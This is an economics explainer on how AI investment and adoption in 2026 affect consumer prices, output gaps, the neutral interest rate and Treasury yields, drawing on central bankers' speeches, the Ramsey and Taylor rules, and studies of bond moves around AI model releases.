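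The bank's staff estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area TFP growth over the next decade if firms adopt it quickly, and about 0.2 points if it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies. In the survey data, AI use has had no effect on jobs so far, and firms that use it intensively, especially for research, have hired more. But some very large companies told the bank that AI is one of the main reasons they expect to hire little.

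European firms buy much of their AI from American companies, so some of the gain leaves Europe. Payments by euro-area residents to owners of intellectual property in the United States have risen fivefold in ten years. If a German firm spends €100 on an American model and produces €150 more with the same staff, German GDP rises by €50.

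## Whether AI is raising or lowering prices

If AI lets firms produce more with the same workers, it should lower their costs and eventually their prices. Building data centres pushes prices up, because it adds to demand for chips, power and labour before it adds much to supply. The upward effect was larger in 2026, when AI probably raised American inflation by about 0.4 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the overshoot above the Federal Reserve's target.

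### Inflation in autumn 2026

The PCE price index, which the Fed targets, rose 3.6% in the year to September and 3.8% in the year to October. The core index, which leaves out food and energy, rose 3.1% and then 3.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index (CPI), a separate measure, rose 0.4% in October after rising 0.6% in September. Cameron (2026) explains in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that the agency could not publish a 12-month rate because the government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025.

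The missing data also make October's rise in PCE inflation less certain. A 12-month rate rises when the newest month's increase is larger than that of the month it replaces. Core PCE prices rose 0.3% in October 2026 and the 12-month rate rose 0.2 points, so the recorded increase for October 2025 must have been only about 0.1%. The BEA takes most consumer prices from the CPI, so it had to estimate that month, and the estimate may have been too low. Inflation was high either way. EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026) reports that the core CPI rose 0.3% in each of the three months to October. That is about 3.7% at an annual rate.

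A change of method complicates comparisons with earlier in the year. Until September the BEA measured consumer software prices with the CPI for "computer software and accessories". Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out in May that this index includes flash drives and blank media, which the BEA's spending category does not. When memory chips became expensive, the BEA therefore recorded a rise in software prices that software buyers had not paid. Storage media may have accounted for about a quarter of the rise in the category between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*

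The replacement combines the old index with producer prices for games and hosting services, and the BEA applied it to the past five years of data. KPMG (2026) expected the September changes to lower annual inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The BEA originally estimated May core inflation at 3.5%, so October's 3.3% is a three-year high only because the revision lowered the earlier figures.

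### Tariffs, energy and AI

Daly (2026), in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at the ESRI International Conference*, distinguishes three overlapping shocks: tariffs from April 2025, energy prices from March 2026 because of the war with Iran, and AI-related prices, which accelerated during 2026. (Daly is president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.)

Consumer energy prices were 16% higher in June than a year earlier, according to the slides for Daly (2026), *Economic Shocks and Monetary Policy*. Energy is about 4% of consumer spending, so it accounted for roughly 0.6 percentage points of that month's 3.7% PCE inflation. Energy prices have since risen and fallen with the fighting. They fell in July, but petrol went from $3.78 to $4.10 a gallon within weeks, Axios reported, and fuel drove much of the CPI's rise in September. Economists at TD, a Canadian bank, find that little of the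 increase has spread to core prices.

Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, separate the effect of tariffs on July inflation from that of AI. For each type of consumer good, they calculate how much tariffs would have raised the price if sellers had passed on the full cost, and compare that with how much faster the price rose than it did in 2015–19. The two were unrelated in December 2025. By July, goods with higher tariffs had clearly higher inflation, and clothing inflation had risen from 0.3% to 3.5%. Mehrotra and Waugh estimate that this relationship accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of core inflation.

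They leave video and computer equipment out of that calculation because tariffs on it are low. The category, which includes software, makes up 2.4% of core spending. Its prices rose 12.2% over the year to July, after falling 6.5% a year in 2015–19. The contribution of the change is

2.4% × (12.2 + 6.5) ≈ 0.45 points

which they give as 0.4 and attribute to AI.

| Estimate | Cause | Period | Points of inflation |
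|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from Daly | Energy | Year to June 2026 | About 0.6 (all items) |
| Federal Reserve staff | Tariffs | February 2026 | 0.8 (core) |
| Mehrotra and Waugh | Tariffs | Year to July 2026 | 0.2 to 0.4 (core) |
| Mehrotra and Waugh | AI, through electronics and software | Year to July 2026 | 0.4 (core) |
| Goldman Sachs | AI, through memory, software and electricity | July 2026 | Over 0.2 (core) |
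| TD | AI | 2026 up to September | 0.7 to 0.8 (core) |

杨's *AI加剧美国通胀？*, a Chinese news report, gives the Goldman estimate, and TD Economics' *US inflation crosscurrents* gives the TD one. Much of the difference between Goldman's estimate and Mehrotra and Waugh's may come from the baseline. If electronics prices would otherwise have been flat instead of falling, Mehrotra and Waugh's method gives 0.3 points. TD's figure is probably not comparable with a 12-month rate because it covers only part of a year, when memory prices rose steeply.

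The larger tariff estimate is hard to reconcile with the AI estimate. Together they total 1.2 percentage points, but all core goods added only a little over 0.7 points more to core inflation in July than they did before the pandemic. Mehrotra and Waugh's own estimates for tariffs and AI total 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is consistent with that increase. However, their method would miss any tariff effect that raised the prices of all goods equally.

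All of these estimates except Goldman's forecasts end before the autumn, and most predate the BEA's new software index. Nobody has yet published a full breakdown of the October figures. Food and energy account for the 0.5-point gap between headline and core inflation that month, but the core rate still combines the effects of AI, tariffs and everything else.

### How AI raises consumer prices

AI affects consumer price indexes because laptops, phones and games consoles need memory from the same factories as AI servers. The servers' own prices do not enter these indexes because servers count as investment. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that some memory chips will cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024.

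If the price of memory triples, a $1,000 laptop containing $80 of memory costs $160 more to make, which is 16% of its original price. Actual price rises have been similar. In June Apple raised laptop and iPad prices by about 15% to 25%, and one MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. The CPI for software and accessories rose a record 14.5% over the year to May, according to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026), and 17% over the year to June. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that by October smartphone prices had risen by a record amount and computer prices were rising at an annualised 25%, or nearly 6% in three months.

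Korean export prices for memory chips, which Soto and colleagues recommend tracking as a measure of AI's costs, are also a useful early signal of electronics prices. Manufacturers pay the new chip price before shops change theirs, so a fall in Korean export prices should reach American consumers some months later.

The effect is unusually large in the United States. Goldman expected software and accessories to add 0.36 points to core PCE inflation at the effect's peak in November, compared with an average of about 0.05 points in other rich economies, because these products have a much larger weight in the American index. That forecast used the software index that the BEA has since replaced. Technology also has a larger weight in the PCE index than in the CPI, according to PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories*, so AI raises the Fed's preferred measure by more.

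Software companies have also raised prices after adding AI. In January 2025 Microsoft increased the price of its consumer office subscription for the first time since 2013, citing its Copilot assistant. Statisticians should treat some of that increase as payment for a better product, but they have to decide how much Copilot is worth to people who may not use it. In Britain, software prices rose 20% in March 2025, which added less than 0.04 percentage points to core inflation.

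Electricity prices affect consumers through household bills and through firms' costs. Goldman estimates that data centres' demand for power adds about 0.08 points to core inflation. Core inflation leaves out household electricity, so the figure probably refers to the full index or to firms' power costs. Household electricity bills are only a little over 1% of consumer spending, so AI would have to raise them by 6% or 7% in a year to add 0.08 points through bills alone. That is probably too much, since residential prices rose by an average of less than 6% a year from all causes between 2020 and 2025. The effect is larger in parts of PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Electricity tariffs could keep rising after construction slows, because utilities recover the cost of new lines and power stations over many years.

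Higher pay for electricians feeds into consumer price indexes very slowly. These indexes leave out house prices and count rents instead, including an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Higher building costs raise rents only as a shortage of homes develops. Repairs count directly but are a small part of spending. The effect over one year is probably close to zero, even though wages in these trades have risen quickly.

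Share gains affect inflation by raising total demand. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed told Horwich that households might be spending an extra 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year out of their share gains since late 2022. Investment in data centres also adds to demand, though weak housing investment has offset some of it. If AI has raised demand by 0.5% to 1% of GDP, and each point adds 0.2 points to inflation (a rough assumption), AI adds 0.1 to 0.2 points to inflation this way. The increase would be spread across restaurants, hotels and other services, so it would not be visible in any single price series.

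AI could also change how firms set prices. Horwich cites Piero Cipollone of the European Central Bank, who warned that pricing algorithms learn to charge more than a competitive market would allow. A switch to such algorithms would raise prices once rather than raise inflation every year, but it could let firms pass on higher oil prices or tariffs faster.

### How AI could lower consumer prices

The fall in token prices hardly affects consumer indexes, because businesses buy most tokens. AI subscriptions are less than 0.1% of consumer spending, so a 40% annual fall in their quality-adjusted price would lower inflation by at most 0.04 percentage points. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model improves, the index probably records no price change.

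Cheaper production could matter much more. If AI raises productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, as the evidence so far suggests, and firms pass on the whole saving, inflation would be lower by the same amount. Horwich reports that European researchers found lower inflation in industries where more firms had adopted AI. That supports the argument, but the industries that adopt AI first may differ in other ways. The comparison also misses the effects of higher chip prices and stronger demand, because they affect adopters and non-adopters alike.

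Output per hour at American firms has grown faster than inflation-adjusted pay. As a result, labour costs per unit of output rose only about 2% over the year to the third quarter, while consumer prices rose about 3.6%. Prices rose faster than labour costs because materials cost more and profits grew. Daly's slides show that producer prices rose 5.5% over the year to June, compared with 3.5% for consumer prices. Executives told Daly that they were using productivity gains to protect their margins, and that AI accounted for only some of those gains.

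Weaker pay in jobs exposed to AI would lower costs further. Suppose those jobs account for a quarter of all pay, and pay in them grows one percentage point a year more slowly. Labour's share of business output is about 53%, so costs would grow 0.13 points more slowly. The pay figures are invented, and there is no clear sign of such an effect yet. Pay growth is weak generally, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

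The table gives a rough contribution for each channel, calculated from the estimates above.

| Channel | Weight in consumer spending | Rough effect on annual inflation | Series to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, electronics and accessories | 2.4% (core) | +0.25 to +0.45 points | Korean chip export prices; CPI for computers and smartphones |
| Electricity | A little over 1% | 0 to +0.08 | Electricity tariffs; CPI for electricity |
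| Construction labour | Indirect, through rents and repairs | About 0 | Electricians' pay; rents |
| Demand from share gains and investment | All spending | +0.1 to +0.2 | Share prices; prices of services |
| Cheaper AI subscriptions | Under 0.1% | 0 to −0.04 | CPI for software |
| Lower costs at firms that use AI | Indirect, through many products | 0 to −0.2 | Unit labour costs by industry |
| Weaker pay in exposed jobs | Indirect, through many products | None visible yet | Pay in information, finance and professional services |

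The lower figure for electronics assumes that the BEA's new method removed 0.2 points, all from this category. The effects total 0.1 to 0.7 points, with a midpoint of 0.4, but the estimate for demand is little more than a guess.

### One price or all prices

A rise in the price of memory chips makes them more expensive relative to other things. Inflation is a continuing rise in prices generally, and higher chip prices do not necessarily cause it.

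Suppose a household spends $3 of every $100 on electronics, and electronics prices rise 20%. The same purchases now cost $100.60, so the price index rises 0.6%. If the household's income has not changed, it has to spend 60 cents less on other things. Restaurants and clothes shops lose a little business and raise prices more slowly. If electronics prices stay at their new level, they add nothing to inflation the next year.

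But if total spending also rises, the household can pay for the laptop and still eat out as often, so other sellers can raise prices too. Prices can also keep rising if people come to expect inflation, because workers ask for larger pay rises and firms increase prices in advance.

AI affects both relative prices and total demand. Tariffs and AI together explain roughly all of the unusual inflation in core goods, which is consistent with a change in relative prices. But core inflation in July was 1.3 percentage points above 2%, and goods explain only about 0.7 points of that. At least 0.6 points came from services, where chips and tariffs have little direct effect on prices. Strong demand could be part of the reason for the excess services inflation, and AI is responsible for some of that demand.

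Inflation expectations have been mostly reassuring. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that longer-term expectations were stable in September and consistent with 2% inflation. Four months earlier, Musalem had described them as drifting up. Daly finds that consumers' expectations for the next year mostly follow petrol prices, whereas in 2021 and 2022 they rose much further than petrol prices did. Surveys in New York and Richmond show that firms expect their costs to rise more than their own prices, which suggests that many cannot pass on the full increase. Firms that sell to other businesses pass on more than those that sell to consumers.

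The danger is that several relative price rises in a row start to look like general inflation. Daly cites research by the economist Oliver Pfäuti that consumers begin to pay close attention to inflation when it reaches about 4%, and that their attention then pushes inflation higher. PCE inflation was 3.8% in October. AI's contribution of 0.4 points could therefore matter more than it would if inflation were 2%, because without it inflation would be further below the threshold.

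### Will AI lower inflation by itself?

Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, is the best-known supporter of this idea. He wrote in November 2025 that AI would be a significant force for lower inflation. The argument is that AI will raise potential output as fast as spending.

Software prices should be among the first to show AI's effect, because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. Consumer and producer prices for software used to fall, but Horwich finds that they have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. These figures are hard to interpret, because storage media distorted the consumer index and software companies now have to pay for tokens and expensive hardware. Still, lower costs for writing code have not yet visibly lowered software prices.

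People who expect AI to lower inflation often point to the late 1990s, when productivity grew quickly and inflation fell. Musalem notes that core CPI inflation went from around 3% towards 2%, but the Fed kept its interest rate above 5% throughout. Productivity growth probably helped, but globalisation and the Asian financial crisis also lowered import and commodity prices.

AI does not necessarily lower inflation in theory either. Musalem explains that a short-lived productivity gain mainly lowers costs, while a lasting one also makes people expect higher incomes and spend more now. That extra demand can push prices up by more than the lower costs bring them down. Larger and more lasting gains from AI therefore make a near-term fall in inflation less certain.

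The claim could still prove right over a longer period. In June, Daly expected AI to lower inflation over five to ten years and did not think it was behind the current increase, according to Reuters' *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation* (2026). By August, the rise in technology prices had led Daly to count AI among the three shocks.

Inflation may also fall for reasons unrelated to productivity. If chipmakers expand and electronics prices go back to falling 6.5% a year, core inflation would be about 0.45 percentage points lower than in July, but that would only reverse the earlier price rise. Slower price growth in industries that use AI heavily, such as legal or accounting services, would be better evidence that AI lowers inflation, as long as demand for their services had not fallen.

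## What faster growth does to the right interest rate

If AI lowers inflation, it will not automatically allow lower interest rates, though people who expect lower inflation often say it will. A central bank has to consider inflation, the output gap and the neutral rate, and faster growth can push them in different directions.

### Gains that have arrived and gains that people expect

Suppose AI lets the same workers and machines produce 1% more (an invented figure). The effect on the output gap depends on whether spending rises before or after the extra capacity arrives.

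| Situation | Potential output | Spending | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain has arrived but nobody has noticed | +1% | 0 | −1% |
| The gain has arrived and people are spending it | +1% | +1% | 0 |
| People expect the gain but it has not arrived | 0 | +1% | +1% |

If the productivity gain arrives unnoticed, firms can fill their orders with less labour. They have spare capacity, so they compete harder on price and inflation falls. The central bank can lower its rate until spending catches up with capacity.

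If people expect a productivity gain before it arrives, households spend some of the income they hope to earn and firms build data centres to be ready. This spending raises demand for workers and materials, whose supply has not grown, so inflation rises. The central bank then has a reason to raise its rate, even if the gain later arrives as expected.

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, drew this distinction in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Goolsbee Warns Against Front-Running Productivity Growth* (2026). Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes it as the difference between 1995, when the gains from computers came as a surprise, and 1999, when firms and shareholders were counting on them. It adds that business leaders take a productivity surge for granted more now than in the 1990s.

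The American evidence looks more like 1999. AI investment and share-price gains added roughly 0.3 to 0.65 percentage points to demand in 2025, while AI probably raised productivity by 0.1 or 0.2 points. On those figures, AI widened the output gap by between 0.1 and 0.55 points. This rough calculation leaves out the capacity of the new data centres.

Reuters reports that Goolsbee told a conference in Japan that an oil shock makes the problem worse. If higher energy prices lower what the economy can produce by 0.5% while expected productivity gains raise spending by 1%, the gap between spending and what the economy can produce is 1.5% instead of 1%.

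### The neutral rate

Economists usually link the neutral rate to growth with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r* = ρ + γg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ (rho) measures impatience, and γ (gamma) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time.

A household that spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $102,000 next year will value an extra dollar less next year, because it will be richer. If γ is 1, the dollar will be worth about 2% less to it. If the household is also impatient and discounts next year by 1%, it will lend only at an interest rate of about 3% or more. At a lower rate, it would rather borrow. When most households feel the same way, the rate rises until enough of them are willing to save.

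Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. Growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had at the time. Growth of 30% a year, which some researchers think AI could cause, gives 31%. They note that economists' usual estimates imply a γ between 0.5 and 5.

That range matters as much as the growth forecast. The European Central Bank estimates that AI could add about 0.15 points a year to euro-area productivity with slow adoption and 0.4 with fast adoption (Reuters, 2026). The table shows how much such gains would raise the neutral rate if consumption grew as much as productivity.

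| Extra growth a year | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 points | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The formula assumes that everyone expects the growth, shares in it equally and is certain of it. It also describes the long run. Over a year or two, a central bank can hold the actual rate well above or below neutral because prices and wages adjust slowly.

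Uncertainty lowers the neutral rate, because people save more when they don't know what they will earn. If growth follows a bell-shaped distribution (strictly, a lognormal one for consumption), the formula becomes

r* = ρ + γg − ½γ² × variance of g

With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 2%, the last term is only 0.08 points. At a standard deviation of 10%, it is 2 points. An AI boom that raised expected growth by one point would add 2 points to the neutral rate, but a rise in the standard deviation from 2% to 10% would cancel nearly all of that increase. A standard deviation of 10% is extreme for a country's consumption, but not for a household whose main earner might lose a job. Chow and colleagues describe models in which households cannot insure against such losses. In the simplest of them, faster growth still raises the rate by the same amount, but from a lower starting point.

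How long the gain lasts also matters. Musalem notes that in the standard textbook model, a temporary rise in productivity lowers the neutral rate. Suppose output is 1% above trend and people expect half of that to disappear within a year. Expected growth is then 0.5 percentage points lower than usual, and with γ at 1, the neutral rate is also 0.5 points lower. A lasting rise in the growth rate raises the neutral rate.

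### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula that roughly matched how the Federal Reserve set rates:

rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

No central bank follows it mechanically, but it shows how the three quantities combine. The table starts from the September 2026 PCE inflation rate of 3.6%. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Illustration | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Rate |
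|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Gains expected but not yet here | 2 | 3.6 | +1 | 6.9 |
| Gains here, inflation unchanged | 2 | 3.6 | −1 | 5.9 |
| Gains here, inflation one point lower | 2 | 2.6 | −1 | 4.4 |

The starting rate is 1 + 3.6 + 0.8 + 0 = 5.4 percent. When AI raises potential output and opens a negative output gap of one point, the rule subtracts half a point. But the higher neutral rate adds a whole point, so the recommended rate rises to 5.9 percent. Each point of inflation moves the rate by 1.5 points, so in this example the rate falls below 5.4 percent only if inflation also drops by more than a third of a point.

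The case for lower rates therefore depends mainly on inflation actually falling. A negative output gap should eventually lower inflation, and a central bank that was sure of the gap could cut rates in advance. But no one can observe the gap directly, and the productivity data needed to estimate it are published late and then revised.

The rule also relies on the economy responding to a gap as it did in the past. In *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, Lenzu (2026) argues that AI could change how firms set prices and pass on costs, so inflation could behave differently even when the usual measures of spare capacity are the same.

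AI's effects so far raise the interest rate the rule prescribes by roughly 0.75 to 1.3 points. If growth is 0.1 to 0.2 points higher and γ is between 1 and 2, the neutral rate is 0.1 to 0.4 points higher. The wider output gap adds 0.05 to 0.3 points, and AI's contribution to inflation, about 0.4 points, adds 0.6. A central bank that ignored one-off rises in chip prices would count only the 0.1 to 0.2 points of inflation that come from stronger demand, and its total would be 0.3 to 1 point.

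### Lane's benchmark

Philip Lane of the European Central Bank works through the same problem for the euro area in his July 2026 speech *AI and monetary policy*. He begins with a simple benchmark in which AI raises productivity permanently and households and firms realise this straight away. In this case, they spend more before most of the gains arrive, and inflation rises early in the transition.

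He then argues that people are unlikely to know in advance how large the gains will be or how long they will last. Households probably learn about them as their pay changes. They are also used to their current standard of living and slow to change it. If spending rises only as fast as incomes, demand and supply grow together and most of the early inflation disappears.

Many people also don't know whether AI will raise their income or end their job. They may save more as a precaution, which lowers both inflation and the neutral rate. Firms that are unsure they can get finance for AI projects may save more too.

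The effect on demand also depends on who receives the income. If AI makes workers more productive, their pay rises by an amount that depends on their bargaining power. If it makes capital more productive, the gains go to owners, who are richer on average and save more of their income. Labour's share of American business output is at a record low, so the United States may be closer to the second case, although AI is only one possible reason for the low share.

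Investment and energy push the other way. Firms have to build computing capacity before they can use it, and electricity prices rise until new supply catches up. Lane cites International Monetary Fund simulations in which AI raises American electricity prices by up to 8.6% by 2030.

The effect on demand also depends on where data centres and their equipment are built. If most data centres are in the United States and China and most of their equipment comes from Asia, investment and energy demand rise only a little in Europe, but Europe still pays more for chips and commodities because global demand for them is higher. If European firms need local data centres to use AI, demand in Europe rises more.

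Europe's neutral rate could even fall. Lane describes a case in which European investors put their money into American and Chinese AI while European firms license the technology. Incomes in Europe would rise, but there would be little to invest in at home, so savings would exceed investment. Euro-area investors hold large amounts of American technology shares, and payments for American intellectual property are growing, which fits parts of this case.

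How long a change in the neutral rate lasts depends on the pattern of adoption. Most technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then stop. Suppose AI raises annual growth from 2% to 3% for ten years, after which growth returns to 2%. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the neutral rate rises from 3% to 4% and then falls back to 3%, even though people remain about 10% richer than they would have been. It stays at 4% only if AI speeds up invention itself, so that growth never slows again.

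Interest rates may not follow a smooth path. Lane refers to Ricardo Caballero's model, in which share prices partly sustain themselves. In the model, interest rates are high while firms are building up capital, then fall sharply because capital has become plentiful and most of the income goes to owners who save it. A loss of confidence along the way can cause a crash. A central bank that raised its estimate of the neutral rate during the building phase could therefore have to lower it quickly.

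Lane thinks AI could also magnify ordinary shocks. Expensive energy would slow the building of new models, tighter credit would hit firms that make or adopt AI, and employers might replace more workers in a recession than they used to. He concludes that the net effect on the neutral rate is uncertain.

Lane's benchmark describes US firms and shareholders better than US workers. Companies have invested far ahead of their revenue, and rising share prices have supported consumption. Workers' real pay has risen slowly, and there is no evidence that most of them are spending in anticipation of AI. The early boost to demand is therefore smaller than in the benchmark and depends more on the stock market.

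### Would lower rates bring the gains sooner?

A different argument for low rates is that cheap borrowing speeds up investment in AI, which raises productivity and lowers inflation later. Musalem accepts that research and investment respond to the cost of finance but thinks that relying on this takes a lot of faith.

The economics of data centres support his doubts. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, and cutting the interest rate by one point saves its owner about $45,000 a year. Even on pessimistic assumptions about rental prices, the rack brings in $2.3 million a year. The saving is about 2% of that revenue, so few decisions to build would depend on it.

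Smaller firms that need loans to retrain staff or replace software might respond more, but they would benefit only if long-term rates fell as well. If lenders thought the central bank was tolerating inflation, they would ask for more interest to make up for it, and long-term rates could rise.

### What long-term yields should show

Under the Ramsey rule, long-term real interest rates should already be high if investors expect growth to accelerate. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to test whether markets expected AI to transform the economy. They also applied it to the possibility that AI kills everyone, since people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. A 1% annual risk of extinction adds about one point to ρ. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative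 AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

The test depends on real rates moving with growth. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. In surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, real rates and expected growth also rise together.

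The bond evidence includes few independent observations. The American series starts in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so only the yields of 1999 to 2002 can be compared with 20 years of later growth, and those 20-year periods overlap almost completely. The survey data are stronger because they cover many countries. Earlier researchers, who estimated expected inflation from past inflation or looked at shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

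Yields are no longer low. On 2 December 2026 the ten-year real yield was 2.91% and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year yield rose from 4.63% on 27 February to 5.66% in early October, then fell to 5.30% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in the ten-year yield between February and September came from the real yield rather than compensation for inflation.

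The rise in Treasury yields could mean that investors expect faster growth, or that they expect the Fed to keep rates high to bring inflation down. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models that attribute much of the year's increase to expected short-term rates. This evidence doesn't distinguish a higher neutral rate from temporarily tight policy.

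The level of yields does put a rough limit on investors' optimism. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption normally grows 2% a year, which gives a real yield of 3%. If investors saw a 10% chance that growth would be 10% a year for the next decade, the ten-year real yield would be about 3.6%. At a 50% chance it would be 6.2%, more than twice the actual level. So if the formula is right, investors do not think a large acceleration this decade is likely. But they could see a 10% chance of one, and it would be hard to detect in yields, because it would add only 0.6 points, no more than the 30-year yield rose between February and November.

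### Yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines Treasury yields around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Real yields also fell, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that good news about growth raises them.

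Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be due to chance. In one test they drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates. In another they kept the release dates and shifted the yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

They also separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where users predict when general artificial intelligence will arrive. The typical forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table gives the probability of seeing changes as large as the actual ones if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

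| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The result for good news is unlikely to be chance over the shorter period, but this is less clear over the longer one. The more a release brought forward the forecast, the more yields tended to fall. The pattern also kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases, and when they allowed for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

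There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, windows of 15 trading days either side of 30 releases add up to 930 trading days, but the whole period has only about 800. The windows therefore overlap, especially in 2025, and the regression has to divide the movement on overlapping days among several releases. Second, yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders test models early (one evaluator had GPT-4.5 a week ahead), but it is not obvious that bond traders would know about a model two or three weeks in advance.

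PIMCO, a bond fund manager, avoids both problems by looking only at the release day. It studied 43 releases since January 2023, including those of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and measured the real interest rate that investors expect for the five years starting five years ahead. That rate rose about one percentage point over the period but fell about one point in total on the release days. If we assume it normally moves about 0.06 points a day, the total for 43 random days would usually be within 0.4 points of zero, so a one-point fall would be unusual.

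Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them, but rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. A theory in which all AI progress lowers yields cannot explain that difference.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields fell by about 0.1 points per release. Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that either expected growth fell by 0.049 points (with γ at 2) or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, fell by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi find both explanations hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points a year, most of the growth that investors would normally expect. They prefer to consider models in which people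 differ from one another.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own shares. If the people whose saving sets the price of government bonds rely on wages, they expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

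Maresca's earlier model (2025) gives the opposite result. Households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine their share of income later. Capital gives them a larger share but bonds don't, so bonds have to pay more interest. Whether the interest rate rises or falls therefore depends on who expects to benefit and what they can buy to prepare.

In Caballero's explanation, yields fall because AI raises the wealth of people who already save a lot, and they put some of the gains into safe assets. This can happen even if nobody becomes poorer.

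Stock prices give these explanations little support. If a model release made shareholders richer, share prices should rise when it happens, but Andrews and Farboodi find that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved around releases as they did around random dates. The difference between open and closed models fits these explanations somewhat better, since open models probably spread the gains more widely.

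Growth may also benefit people without making them want to borrow. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. Chow and colleagues discuss a related case where growth comes from new goods rather than more of the old ones. If AI leads to treatments that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar in 2040 could be worth as much as one now, and people would have no reason to save less.

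Another explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer, which lowers yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect on the budget. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. On that basis, only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release would explain the 0.09-point fall in yields they report around 17 releases.

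This calculation is sensitive to events far in the future, because the official projections imply deficits for the next 30 years and the debt's entire value therefore rests on surpluses after 2055. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. The market evidence is mixed too. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields on high-quality corporate bonds also fell after good news. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it did not. The cost of insuring against an American default barely changed.

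The explanations have different consequences for a central bank.

| Why yields fell | Expected growth | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investors became less optimistic about growth | Lower | Lower |
| The gains go to people who save most of them | Higher | Lower |
| Workers save more because they fear for their jobs | Higher or unchanged | Lower |
| Government debt looks safer | Higher | Higher |

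In the last case, long-term yields fall because the term premium shrinks. This is the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. It is not part of the neutral rate, and Kung and colleagues in fact assume that real interest rates rise one-for-one with growth in the long run.

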